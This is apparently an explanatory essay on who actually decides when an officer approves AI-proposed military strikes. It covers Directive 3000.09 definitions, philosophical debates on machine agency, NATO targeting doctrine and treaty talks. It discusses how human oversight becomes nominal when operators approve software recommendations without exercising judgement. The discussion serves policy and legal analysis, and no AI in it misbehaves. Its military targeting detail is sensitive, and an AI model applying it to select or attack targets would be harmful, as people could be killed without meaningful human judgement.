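# Who decides when a person approves an AI system's attack: human and machine agency in human-in-the-loop weapons

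## What "human in the loop" means and what it leaves open

A military system has a human in the loop when it can use force only after a person gives a command or an approval. Governments often cite this arrangement as assurance that people, not machines, decide whom to attack. The term covers very different systems, from a missile that an operator aims at one ship to software that searches drone video and intelligence records and lists targets for a person to approve one by one.

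Suppose an officer is reviewing a list of targets that software has found, ranked and briefly described. The officer reads one description and presses "approve", and ten minutes later an aircraft bombs the building. Formally the officer decided, since there would have been no strike without the approval. Yet the officer may never have looked at the underlying evidence, had no way of knowing what the software had left off the list, and may have approved the previous fifty entries the same way. A colleague might open the video for every entry and look for civilians before approving it. Both officers leave the same record for any given strike, so the record does not show who was the operative decision-maker, meaning the party whose choice in fact settled whether to attack and what to attack.

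### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that leads to an attack. The simplest way to distinguish a person's possible positions relative to it is by what happens if that person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no attack takes place. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody is in a position to stop it.

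The degree of human control over a weapon can change during flight. A pilot may steer a drone by radio until jamming cuts the link, and then onboard software finishes the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that in such a case only what people did before launch counts when lawyers assign liability.

The labels also leave open what the person approves. Someone who launches a drone to hunt for tanks in a valley has given a command without which the drone would have attacked nothing. That person is in the loop for the launch but not for the choice of tank. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it has a human in the loop. The labels do not rank systems by how much human thought goes into an attack, either. A supervisor with ten minutes to watch an engagement and stop it may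 exercise more judgement than an operator with ten seconds to approve one.

### The definitions in US Directive 3000.09

International forums have no generally accepted definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Tan (2026) also complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. Much of the debate therefore uses the wording of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

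In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was worried about a rapid revision, and asked about safeguards if it limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force. The deadline passed in early September, and on September 27 *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the Pentagon had not released new guidelines. Anyone assessing a US strike or system after that date would need to check which version was in force.

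Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes systems with a human on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can override the weapon. A semi-autonomous system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Most weapons with a human in the loop are semi-autonomous.

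Three details of the wording matter for the officer at the screen.

- The department reads "target selection" narrowly, as the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A specific group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is a general class, and an operator who picks only the class has not selected a target in the directive's sense.
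- A semi-autonomous weapon may do a great deal by itself. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, put selected targets in order of priority and time the shot. It stays semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select.
- The test for an autonomous system is what it can do, while the test for a semi-autonomous one is what it is for. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets they chose. The same missile, fired carelessly into a crowded strait, could pick out a ship that nobody had selected.

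The classification affects whether a weapon needs senior review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the department exempts several uses, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode do not need this review. This gives developers a reason to keep an approval step in the design, regardless of what the step contributes.

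The directive addresses the quality of the operator's decision. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give transparent feedback on the system's status, and it requires the people who use the weapon to do so with appropriate care. But these are mostly requirements for design, training and testing, and a weapon can meet all of them even if its operator on a given day approves every attack it proposes.

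### Software that recommends and weapons that strike

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions to people but does not itself apply force. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the department's military dictionary. On a plain reading, software that only draws up target lists is not subject to the directive's testing rules or senior review. The weapon used in the attack may be an ordinary guided bomb that raises no question of autonomy. In that case, regulators examine the bomb but not the software that found the target.

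Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object to this in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that the definition depends on the human's role in targeting, not on what a system is made of, so it should cover software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike. They would count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands one. Their aim is for the United States to field such software sooner, under rules that fit it.

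Even this wider definition would exclude software that waits for an officer to press "approve", because such software does not engage targets without further intervention. It would be covered only once someone removed the approval step. The proposal deals with the step after decision support, and leaves open how much the officer's approval matters while it is still required.

It is reasonable to treat advice differently from force, because bad advice harms nobody until a person acts on it, and that person may have information the software lacks, such as that a family moved into the building last week. Both reasons depend on someone catching the errors. If staff accept every proposal, the targets attacked are the same as the targets proposed, and removing the approval step would change only the speed. Each acceptance would then be a nominal approval, one that procedure requires but that adds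 little or no judgement of the person's own.

Commanders may accept most of the software's proposals because the proposals are good and have been checked carefully, or because the commanders did most of their thinking earlier, when they set the criteria that the software applies. A high acceptance rate therefore does not prove that they approve attacks without exercising judgement, but it is a reason to look further, as is a high volume of targets. According to Yu, the Washington Post reported that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Whether that left time for judgement depends on how many people shared the checking and what each of them had to check, neither of which the figure shows.

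### Three questions that people run together

"Who decided?" can mean at least three things: who actually made the choice, who is morally responsible for it, or who is legally liable for it. People arguing about AI in targeting often shift from one meaning to another.

Who made the choice in a particular attack is a question of fact about which of the undecided details each party settled. The choice may be divided, as when a commander chooses the district and the hour and software chooses the house. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be a decision-maker in any full sense, but an investigator can establish whose selection determined the outcome without resolving that disagreement.

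Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or owes an explanation, and it does not depend only on who made the choice. An officer who approves fifty targets without reading them has chosen very little, and may be blameworthy for that reason. The superior who allowed ten seconds for each target may be blameworthy too. Legal liability depends on what a given body of law requires, such as intent, knowledge, or a failure to take precautions, and on whether that law applies to the person. A software company may have shaped every strike in a campaign without being liable to the victims in any court.

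Who chose the victims of an attack, who is morally responsible and who is criminally liable can have different answers, as a Russian attack in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026 shows. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, operators programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. It flew with no link to any operator, failed to clear a building, and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. He writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". On his account, it seems that neither the drone's software nor any person chose those three people. The operators can still be morally responsible, because they sent a weapon they could not watch into a place where people lived. He expects that a prosecution would probably fail because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, but adds that such an attack could still breach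 the duty to verify targets. He also reports the opposing view that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for what follows.

Official statements tend to answer the questions about responsibility but not the factual question of who chose the target. Under the AI principles in the directive, Department of Defense personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. This sensible rule prevents a commander from blaming the software, but it cannot show that the commander chose the target. Similarly, a navy may hold a captain answerable for a collision that happened while the captain was asleep, even though the captain was not steering.

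### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase "human in the loop" leaves open how much the person must contribute. The best-known answer is "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons, put forward in 2013. Article 36 argued that someone who merely presses a fire button when a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. The phrase has since become a contested standard for how much a person must know, judge and be able to change when force is used.

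The rival American phrase is a few months older than "meaningful human control". Since 2012, US policy has required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Control suggests that the person can still affect what the weapon does, whereas a commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, and have no influence afterwards. "Meaningful" also suggests a minimum that every system must reach, while "appropriate" suggests a level that varies with the circumstances.

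American diplomats defend that flexibility. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani set out the diplomats' case in *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) used over a city. In the US view, the law of war already demands human judgement where it matters, and a fixed threshold would be arbitrary. At UN talks in March 2026, where more than 70 states backed a binding standard, the US delegation rejected the words "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Mako and Al-Thani doubt that such a flexible standard would hold up in a long, high-volume campaign. They cite accounts from Gaza in which operators did little more than approve the software's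 recommendations.

The objection has merit, but "meaningful" is not much easier to apply than "appropriate". Neither word specifies how long the officer must take, what the officer must have seen or how often officers should refuse. Allies' wording also varies. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from one British document and "meaningful human control" from another, while NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A lawyer who knows which phrase binds a given force still has to find out what happened when the officer approved the attack.

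### What to establish in a real case, and in what order

Someone judging a particular strike does best to establish how the choice was made before considering blame. Otherwise, they will rely on rank and procedure and conclude that the officer made the decision because the officer signed.

1. Establish what the person approved. It may have been one building, a particular convoy, or any vehicle of a certain type within an area. Whatever the approval left open, something or someone else settled.
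2. Reconstruct what came before the approval. This means finding out which data the software searched, what it discarded, how it ranked and described the target, and which people had set its criteria.
3. Find out what the person knew and did: the evidence on the screen, the time available, any checks made, and whether refusing was a real option.
4. Ask whether the person's judgement could have changed the result. Earlier refusals are useful evidence here, particularly if strikes went ahead in spite of them.
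5. Consider moral responsibility, and look beyond the desk to whoever set the pace, wrote the criteria or bought the system knowing how people would use it.
6. Apply the law to each party separately. The official classification matters at this point, because it determines which reviews the system should have passed before anyone used it.

A lawyer who wants only to hold a state responsible for the conduct of its armed forces can sometimes skip the early steps, since the state may be responsible for a strike no matter which of its officers or machines picked the target. But a case against an individual officer usually centres on what the officer knew, intended and could have prevented, and the evidence for that comes from the first four steps.

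## Whether a machine can be a decision-maker

Philosophers disagree about whether software makes a decision when it settles a detail of an attack that people left open. This matters in practice because if machines cannot decide anything, it seems to follow that a person must have made the decision, however little that person did.

In a hypothetical case, a crew launches a loitering munition into a valley to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. The crew sets the search area, a two-hour time limit and a target profile, which is the description the munition compares with what its sensors detect. Three radars in the valley fit the profile. The crew does not know how many there are and has no radio link to the munition after launch. The software compares the three signals, and the munition dives on the eastern radar because its signal is the strongest. The eastern radar is beside a village, while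 the other two are in open country.

The crew decided to attack a radar in the valley, but none of them picked the eastern one. The remaining dispute is whether the munition picked it in a sense that makes the munition a decision-maker and, if not, who did.

### Agency in degrees

Agency is the capacity to act on goals and information, though accounts differ on what else it requires. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the philosopher Nyholm (2017) treats it as a matter of degree. He distinguishes four levels, each based on the functions a system can perform within a limited domain such as road traffic.

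1. Basic agency is the pursuit of a goal on the basis of representations of the surroundings. Nyholm borrows an example from another philosopher, Philip Pettit: a robot that roams a room, looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
2. Principled agency is the pursuit of a goal within rules, as when players try to score without breaking the rules of the game.
3. Supervised and deferential agency adds an authority, such as a referee, who watches and can stop the agent or take over.
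4. Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism of one's actions, and to defend or change them on the basis of principles.

The munition has basic agency, because it uses sensor data to pursue a goal. It also has principled agency, because it stays inside the search area and stops searching after two hours. It is less clear whether anyone supervises it, since nobody can stop it after launch. Nyholm would probably say that someone does, because he counts commanders as supervisors if they can stop using a robot that performs badly, and engineers if they can alter its hardware or software. The munition does not have responsible agency, because it cannot discuss why it hit the eastern radar.

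Responsible agency separates people from machines less clearly now than it did when Nyholm wrote in 2017. A chatbot can defend a target recommendation and revise it when an analyst objects. Nyholm's definition requires that an agent understand the criticism, however, and the chatbot's answers alone do not show whether it does.

Nyholm also distinguishes between acting alone and acting with others, which for supervised agents depends on who took the initiative. A small child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. A child who rakes leaves because the parent said so is collaborating with the parent, even if the child does most of the work. Military robots resemble the child with the rake, since officers set their goals. Nyholm applies this to responsibility by imagining a bank robbery that an adult starts and supervises. The adult is responsible, even though a child carries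 the gun and does most of the robbing.

Nyholm holds the people who initiate, supervise and manage a robot responsible for what it does. The same reasoning suggests that the crew and its commanders decided to destroy a radar, and that the munition settled a detail on their behalf.

Nyholm proposes identifying the people who matter most by asking who supervises the robot, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands at least roughly how it works. In the valley, different people meet these criteria. The crew started the attack but could not stop it. The engineers supplied the preference for the strongest signal and understand the software best. Nobody could watch. Nyholm acknowledges it can be very difficult to say who is most responsible, and he does not try to settle it.

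Nyholm's broad notion of supervision is a weakness when judging a single strike. A commander who withdraws the munition from service next month will prevent later mistakes but had no influence over which radar it hit today. Nyholm accepts that people might lose control of a machine altogether and that his account would not then apply, but he is thinking of machines that nobody can switch off or update. A munition that is out of reach for two hours falls between those and an ordinary supervised robot.

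### Partners or instruments

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that such machines have supervised agency but denies that they collaborate with anyone. Philosophers of action generally hold that a shared intention distinguishes two people taking a walk together from two strangers who happen to walk side by side, so Köhler asks whether a machine could share an intention.

On two well-known theories it could not. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention take on obligations to each other, and Köhler argues that only moral agents can have such obligations. John Searle treats the intention behind "we are going for a walk" as a basic biological phenomenon, which rules out machines from the start. Michael Bratman's theory demands less, and Köhler thinks it gives Nyholm his best chance. Under Bratman's theory, two agents share an intention to do something if:

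- each intends that the two of them do it;
- each intends that they do it because of both intentions, and by way of plans that fit together; and
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

A self-driving car can take its passenger home without meeting any of these conditions. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car aims at a destination. Neither has to intend that they drive home together. Similarly, the munition needs the goal of reaching a radar that fits the profile, but no representation of the crew or its plan. Köhler argues that a chain of command makes no difference, because a subordinate who acts jointly with a superior must still share the intention. He leaves open whether someone could build a machine that meets Bratman's conditions.

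Köhler proposes instead that people use these machines as instruments, much as they use trained animals. A police dog perceives its surroundings and pursues goals, but under familiar rules, people are responsible when it bites someone. Trainers must prepare the dog properly for its job and warn users about the risks, and handlers must make sure it does not harm bystanders. Köhler thinks the rules for AI should be stricter, because designers and users have more control over a machine than people have over a dog.

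He does not accept unpredictability as an excuse, because sending out an armed robot whose behavior nobody can predict is reckless. If the robot is reliable but imperfect, its users take a known risk and are often responsible when something goes wrong. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, the harm was an accident, as with any other tool. The crew in the valley would therefore have to explain why it released the munition without finding out what was near the radars.

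This account of responsibility is convincing, but an investigator could not use it to determine who made the choice. Suppose a handler releases a dog at three fleeing suspects and the dog brings down the slowest. The handler is responsible for the bite, but the dog singled out that suspect. Similarly, one can call the munition an instrument and still say that its software, not the crew, selected which radar to hit.

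### Carrying out other people's choices

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks this middle position makes no sense. In his view, a weapon either is a full moral agent, able to respond to moral reasons and bear responsibility, or is not an agent in any morally relevant sense. If it is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, but it might also have rights, and reprogramming it or sending it to war could wrong it. If it is not an agent, the people who programmed and used it remain responsible, according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently.

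Robillard favours the view that these weapons are not agents. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the journal article on which he based the essay, he describes the weapon as a social institution in physical form. He sees no moral difference between running a set of decision procedures as software and having an office building full of workers carry them out. On this account, people had already made all the choices that led to the eastern radar. An engineer decided that the munition should prioritise the strongest signal, an analyst wrote the target profile and the crew drew the search area. Together they had settled on the eastern radar without knowing it, as a committee can produce a result none of its members wanted.

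Robillard calls it incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but cannot be responsible for them. Robert Sparrow's well-known argument that nobody could fairly answer for the harm such a weapon causes depends on both claims. But dogs and small children make choices without being morally responsible for them, so it seems possible to choose without being a full moral agent.

A reader who commented on Robillard's essay raised a more practical difficulty. If engineers program a weapon to learn and then fire based on what it has learned, many people contribute to each shot, but each has only a weak connection to it. Even if some of them are responsible in principle, it may be impossible in practice to work out which.

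Machine learning also weakens the claim that programmers made the choice. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz describes software that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs in photographs. The software relied on the background, since wolves tended to appear on snow and dogs on grass. If engineers had trained the munition on recordings of radar signals, it might have favoured the eastern radar because of some feature nobody had considered. The engineers would have chosen the recordings and the training method, and they should have tested the result, but they would not have chosen that feature as a reason to attack.

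Wood (2026) agrees that machines do not decide. He says they execute processes, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating. He asks whether a machine extends a person's will or the person has handed that will over to it. He calls a system "will-extending" if its users know it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to set limits on it. He calls it "will-offloading" if it leads people to defer to it instead of using their own judgement.

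Wood argues that a weapon can extend its user's will even if nobody can contact it after launch. Users can restrict where and when it operates, and what its sensors must detect before it strikes. He separates the policy loop, in which people set the rules for an attack, from the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them, and holds that control depends on the policy loop. In one of his examples, a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map sends a weapon that can do this. Each vehicle it destroys is one the soldier wanted to destroy. If the weapon mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, Wood considers it still under the soldier's control as long as the soldier knew of the risk and took precautions, just as a grenade is under the control of a soldier who throws it into a building that might contain civilians.

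In that example, the soldier wanted to destroy every vehicle in the square, whereas in the radar case the crew wanted to destroy one radar and did not specify which. If the crew would have been equally content with any of the three radars, the munition did what the crew wanted, and its selection among them hardly matters. But if the crew would have avoided the radar beside the village had it known of the danger, the crew did not will the choice that mattered most. Wood could answer that the crew had control and used it negligently, like someone who fires a rifle into the air.

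This may be a fair verdict on the crew, but it depends heavily on how one describes what the crew wanted. A commander who orders the destruction of all hostile equipment in a province has, in a sense, willed every strike that follows, but the broader the order, the less the commander has actually chosen. Wood partly guards against this by calling for narrow limits on area and time, and he rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. He does not say how narrow the limits must be for the choice of a particular target to count as the user's own.

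### Agency that people and machines share

Nyholm, Köhler, Robillard and Wood all think it is possible to separate what the person did from what the machine did. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) doubts this. She describes human agency as the capacity to make choices and act. When soldiers work with AI, she argues, agency is distributed between people and machines and arises from their interaction, so it can't be understood by studying either alone.

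One of her reasons is that people design the software and label much of the data it learns from, so a machine's part in a decision always involves human choices. The machine also changes what people can do. Decision-support software lets officers search far more data than they otherwise could, but it leaves out context they need to understand how people behave.

Schwarz similarly rejects the idea that weapons are neutral, passive tools. She adopts Katherine Hayles's term "cognitive assemblage" for a network of people and technical systems in which each affects what the others decide. Her examples include ATLAS, a US Army programme to speed up targeting from ground vehicles. Its software lists "objects of interest", and the operator can choose only from that list.

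On the distributed view, the attack in the valley involved much more than a launch and a dive. Suppose planning software recommended the valley based on intercepted signals, the analyst built the target profile from recordings that another program had sorted, and the crew trusted the munition because it had worked well the week before. The strike on the eastern radar then resulted from all these contributions, and the question of which one chose it may have no good answer.

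This account is often accurate, and it discourages investigators from looking only at the last person to press a button. However, an investigator could accept all of it and still not know who decided. Bode places practices on a spectrum from human to machine agency but gives no way to measure where a particular practice falls. She acknowledges that distributed agency is not a straightforward problem to solve. She advises militaries to map their own practices and then judge where they can accept a larger role for machines. She suggests that a larger role may be less troubling when software processes data than when it nominates targets.

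Schwarz holds that agency is spread across the parts of a system, but also that the task of exercising moral agency "must fall fully to the human". The two views are compatible but in tension, because the officer who approves a strike has the whole duty and only some of the influence. Schwarz's main point is that these systems take away the time and understanding that people need for the task, but she does not say how much influence is enough.

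Agency can also be distributed very unequally. In the valley, the analyst settled the type of radar, the crew settled the area and the hours, and the software settled which of the three radars to hit. An investigator can often list who settled what, which is more informative than saying that agency was distributed.

### Reasons and moral understanding

Some philosophers require much more of a decision-maker. They hold that deciding means acting for a reason, so a decision-maker must treat some consideration as counting for or against the act. A soldier might attack a radar because it guides missiles, or hold back because a village is close. The munition dives in response to a strong signal, but on this view the signal only causes the dive, and the munition does not treat it as a reason.

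The best-known argument along these lines comes from Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply that rejects the argument, they think that a machine cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death, and that it would therefore be wrong to deploy strongly autonomous weapons even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as people do. They also think that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, which makes it doubtful that anyone could program it.

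Their conclusion is about whether to use these weapons, and the argument is compatible with machines making decisions of a kind. The claim that machines never decide requires the further premise that a choice made without reasons is not a decision.

The critics' replies help show how much this addition can demand. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that soldiers do not always act as they should. It argues that, as far as reasons go, a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This argument defends the weapons, but it also bears on what deciding involves. A soldier who attacks the eastern radar out of hatred for the villagers has still decided to attack it, so deciding requires at most acting for some reason, not for a good one.

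Whether a machine can do even that depends on what one takes a mind to be. Köhler assumes a functionalist theory, in which a state counts as a goal or belief if it plays the right part in producing behaviour. By that standard, he thinks AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably has the goal of winning. Someone who thinks having a reason takes more than this will deny that the program has any, and examining the munition's code will not settle their disagreement.

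Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, asks what a machine would need to be a moral agent, meaning one that can have duties and deserve blame. She does not require a human body or feelings, and she thinks most states and companies qualify because they can deliberate, act on the result, and reflect on their conduct and revise their rules. Current machines cannot reflect in this way. Her example is the Phalanx, a ship-defence system that can find, track and engage a target by itself. Its autonomy is only reactive, because it follows the plans of its engineers and operators. A machine with what she calls reflexive autonomy could evaluate and revise its own code and act on its own reasons. It could also choose to violate the ethics of war, so she thinks it close to incoherent to hope for weapons that are both fully autonomous and certain to behave well.

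Erskine accepts that machines make decisions and act on them. By her standard, though, the choice of the eastern radar was not the munition's own, because the munition could not question whether a strong signal was a good reason to attack anything. Her standard suits questions of duty and blame, but it would be too strict as a general test of deciding. As she notes, very young children are not moral agents either, yet a four-year-old can decide which of three biscuits to take. Anyone who does not call the munition's selection a decision will need another word for it, because it still determined which radar the munition destroyed and whether the village was in danger.

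### Why the person may not have decided either

Robillard and Wood would deny that the munition decided anything, and Erskine would deny that the choice was truly its own. That does not mean that a person who approves an attack must have decided on it, even if nobody else could have.

Suppose the munition keeps its radio link, reports the eastern radar to an officer and waits. The officer has thirty seconds, sees only a symbol on a map, and approves, as with every earlier report. Now suppose the officer has a die instead of the software, assigns two faces to each of the three radars, rolls it and attacks whichever radar comes up. Nobody thinks a die is an agent, but the officer who rolls it has still decided only to attack some radar, not which one. An officer who approves whatever the software reports contributes no more to the choice among the radars. The software may be much better than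 a die at picking targets, which can make it sensible to rely on, but this adds nothing to the officer's own judgement.

Wood and Erskine both describe how people come to defer in this way. Wood's main example of a will-offloading system is software that recommends targets. The recommendation arrives before the person has thought about the matter, and it influences their thinking afterwards. Wood says that not all such software has this effect, because design and training make a difference. Where it does, people can hand over their will even if they make every strike choice themselves. A strike by a weapon with nobody in the loop may therefore carry out a human decision more fully than one an officer has approved from a list.

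Erskine discusses the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic gun turret that can find and track targets by itself. In the version she describes, it fires only after an operator enters a password and gives a manual command. She warns that an operator who accepts the machine's targets uncritically may come to see herself as an "obedient recipient of instructions", but insists that the decisions remain the operator's. Wood, by contrast, says that people who defer to a machine in this way are "not meaningfully controlling anything". Erskine is concerned with who must answer for the shot, while Wood is concerned with whether the person's judgement shaped it.

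Even if machines are agents, the person who approves an attack may still have decided on it. Commanders have always taken advice from human intelligence officers, who are plainly agents. A commander who studies the evidence, rejects the radar the adviser recommended and chooses another has made a decision, and would have made one if the adviser were a machine.

Whether the officer who approved the attack made the decision depends on what the officer knew, considered and could have changed. An investigator can examine these things without a theory of machine agency, so even someone who thinks that software only executes processes can accept a finding that the software was the operative decision-maker.

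## Dividing an attack into its separate decisions

An officer who approves an attack decides only what earlier choices have left open. By the time a target appears on the screen, people and machines have already determined where to look, what to look for, which objects to discard and how close a match has to be. An investigator needs a list of those choices before judging the approval. Military doctrine provides much of that list, because large forces divide the work of choosing targets among many staff and write down who does what.

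### How NATO chooses targets

NATO calls this work joint targeting, which its 2021 doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines as selecting and prioritising targets and matching each with a suitable response. Staff must make a legal assessment before any engagement, so calling something a "target" does not give anyone permission to attack it.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, follows the doctrine through its two methods, deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know to be in the area. Selection runs through these steps:

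1. **Guidance.** The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, approves the sets of targets that staff may consider at all. The commander adds priorities and names things that forces must not strike.
2. **Discovery.** Analysts search for objects of interest. Standards fixed in advance say how accurate and how recent a detection must be.
3. **Development.** Staff establish what an object is, where it is, what it does and why it matters, and put it on a list of candidates.
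4. **Quality control.** Staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible.
5. **Validation.** A board considers whether the object is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. The object then goes on the list of valid targets, on a restricted list or on the no-strike list.
6. **Nomination and approval.** Staff put forward valid targets for the coming period, rank them, work out which weapons would suit them and assess the likely harm to civilians. The joint force commander approves the final list, which is an order to attack.
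7. **Positive identification.** Immediately before the attack, the crew confirms that the object in front of it is the one the board validated.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that need an immediate response and were not included in the deliberate process. Analysts may have lost track of a known launcher, or nobody may have expected it. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. In the first three, operators detect the object, establish its position and identity, and keep watching it. At the "target" step, one person with the necessary authority checks the rules of engagement and the estimate of civilian harm, then decides whether to approve the attack. The last two steps follow the attack. A single team often does all of this within minutes, so one officer may have to settle in a single decision what deliberate targeting divides between a validation board and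 a commander.

The doctrine does not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, and a soldier under fire may make the whole choice alone. Other forces divide the work differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several countries' doctrines into four phases: (1) setting goals, (2) developing targets and choosing the means of attack, (3) carrying out the mission, and (4) assessing the result. Force is applied only in the third phase, but they point out that the decision to use it can start in any of the first three. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision-support systems operate across several.

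### Selection as a gradual narrowing

Sari argues that selecting a target involves a series of choices. Selection requires alternatives, criteria for comparing them and a decision to prefer some over others. NATO staff repeat this process, applying political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria to a shrinking pool of candidates until a few remain.

On this account, the officer who gives the final approval chooses only from the targets that earlier steps have left on the list. The officer cannot choose the best target if an analyst or a program discarded it in the first hour, but may be the last person able to remove a school bus that an early step let through.

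Counting how many candidates each step removed shows roughly where the list narrowed, but it can mislead. A lawyer's decision to strike one hospital from a list of twenty may matter more than a program's removal of 5,000 farm tractors, which settles nothing contentious. A board that passes every candidate may have examined each one carefully or not at all. Doctrine also describes how the process should run, but a busy headquarters may merge or skip steps.

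Software is now used at every stage. Sari describes programs that detect objects in video, match them against profiles, rank them and check one source against another. He says quality control is harder to automate because it depends on judging how far to trust a source. He finds no existing system that automates the whole process, but notes that in some cases the operator now only confirms what the software proposes.

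### How much of the selection a weapon can take over

Sari distinguishes three forms that selection by a weapon could take. At one extreme, the weapon would run the entire process, from discovery to positive identification. He considers this unrealistic for now, because the weapon would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to the wider intelligence network and the ability to judge sources. His argument is convincing about what a munition can carry, but it applies less to a chain of linked machines, in which software at a headquarters could do most of the selecting and then dispatch a fairly simple drone.

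At the other extreme, the weapon engages only a target that people have preselected. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not select a target. A missile with a seeker may recognise features of the ship it was fired at and steer towards them to improve its aim, but it does not choose between that ship and another.

In intermediate cases, a person chooses a category of target and the weapon finds objects that fit it. The operator might specify a type of vehicle and an area. The weapon searches the area, compares what it detects with a target profile and attacks whatever matches. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radars, works this way, as did the munition in the valley that dived on the eastern radar. If several objects match, the weapon may also have to rank them.

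### Choosing a category and choosing an instance

A category is a kind of thing, such as mobile rocket launchers, and an instance is one particular launcher. In Sari's example, knowing that launchers in general are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. He therefore holds that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the particular object, not to its category.

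Mistakes at the two levels call for different inquiries. If a commander allows attacks on every white van in a town, the category itself is wrong, and an investigator can see that from the order. If the order covers only rocket launchers and a drone destroys a lorry carrying pipes, the order may have been sound, and the investigator has to find out who or what identified the lorry as a rocket launcher.

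A category can be so narrow that choosing it amounts to choosing a particular object. "The launcher on the north bridge" describes one vehicle if only one launcher is there. But the person has chosen that object only if they know which one fits the description. The crew in the valley wanted one radar destroyed and did not know that three fitted the profile. It therefore helps to ask how many objects fitted the description at the time and whether the person knew which ones they were.

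With machine learning, the category that software applies may differ slightly from the one the commander chose. Sari notes that some systems classify objects by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so their reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. A commander may have authorised attacks on launchers while the software in effect searches for long vehicles with tubes on top, which would include some drilling rigs. The category would then have changed when engineers chose training pictures to represent launchers, without anyone deciding to attack drilling rigs.

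### Whether "select" includes "identify"

Diplomats have argued over these distinctions since 2014 in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. From 2017 the main forum was the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). One long dispute was over whether "selecting" a target includes "identifying" it.

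According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) at first listed several separate functions. In 2015 it adopted a broad definition in which selecting a target covered searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. The United Kingdom took a narrower view in 2018, saying that the Phalanx ship-defence gun could detect a target from parameters that people had set but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning. The chair of the expert group removed "identify" from the draft in May 2025 on the ground that "select" already included it. Some states objected that these were distinct phases of targeting, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) restored the word in December.

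Part of the trouble is that "identify" has several meanings. Sari finds at least five in the talks. Applied to a vehicle on a road, they would be:

- something is there, as opposed to background noise;
- this is the very vehicle that we were sent to attack;
- this vehicle matches the stored profile of a launcher;
- launchers have these features, so the profile should contain them;
- this vehicle is a lawful target.

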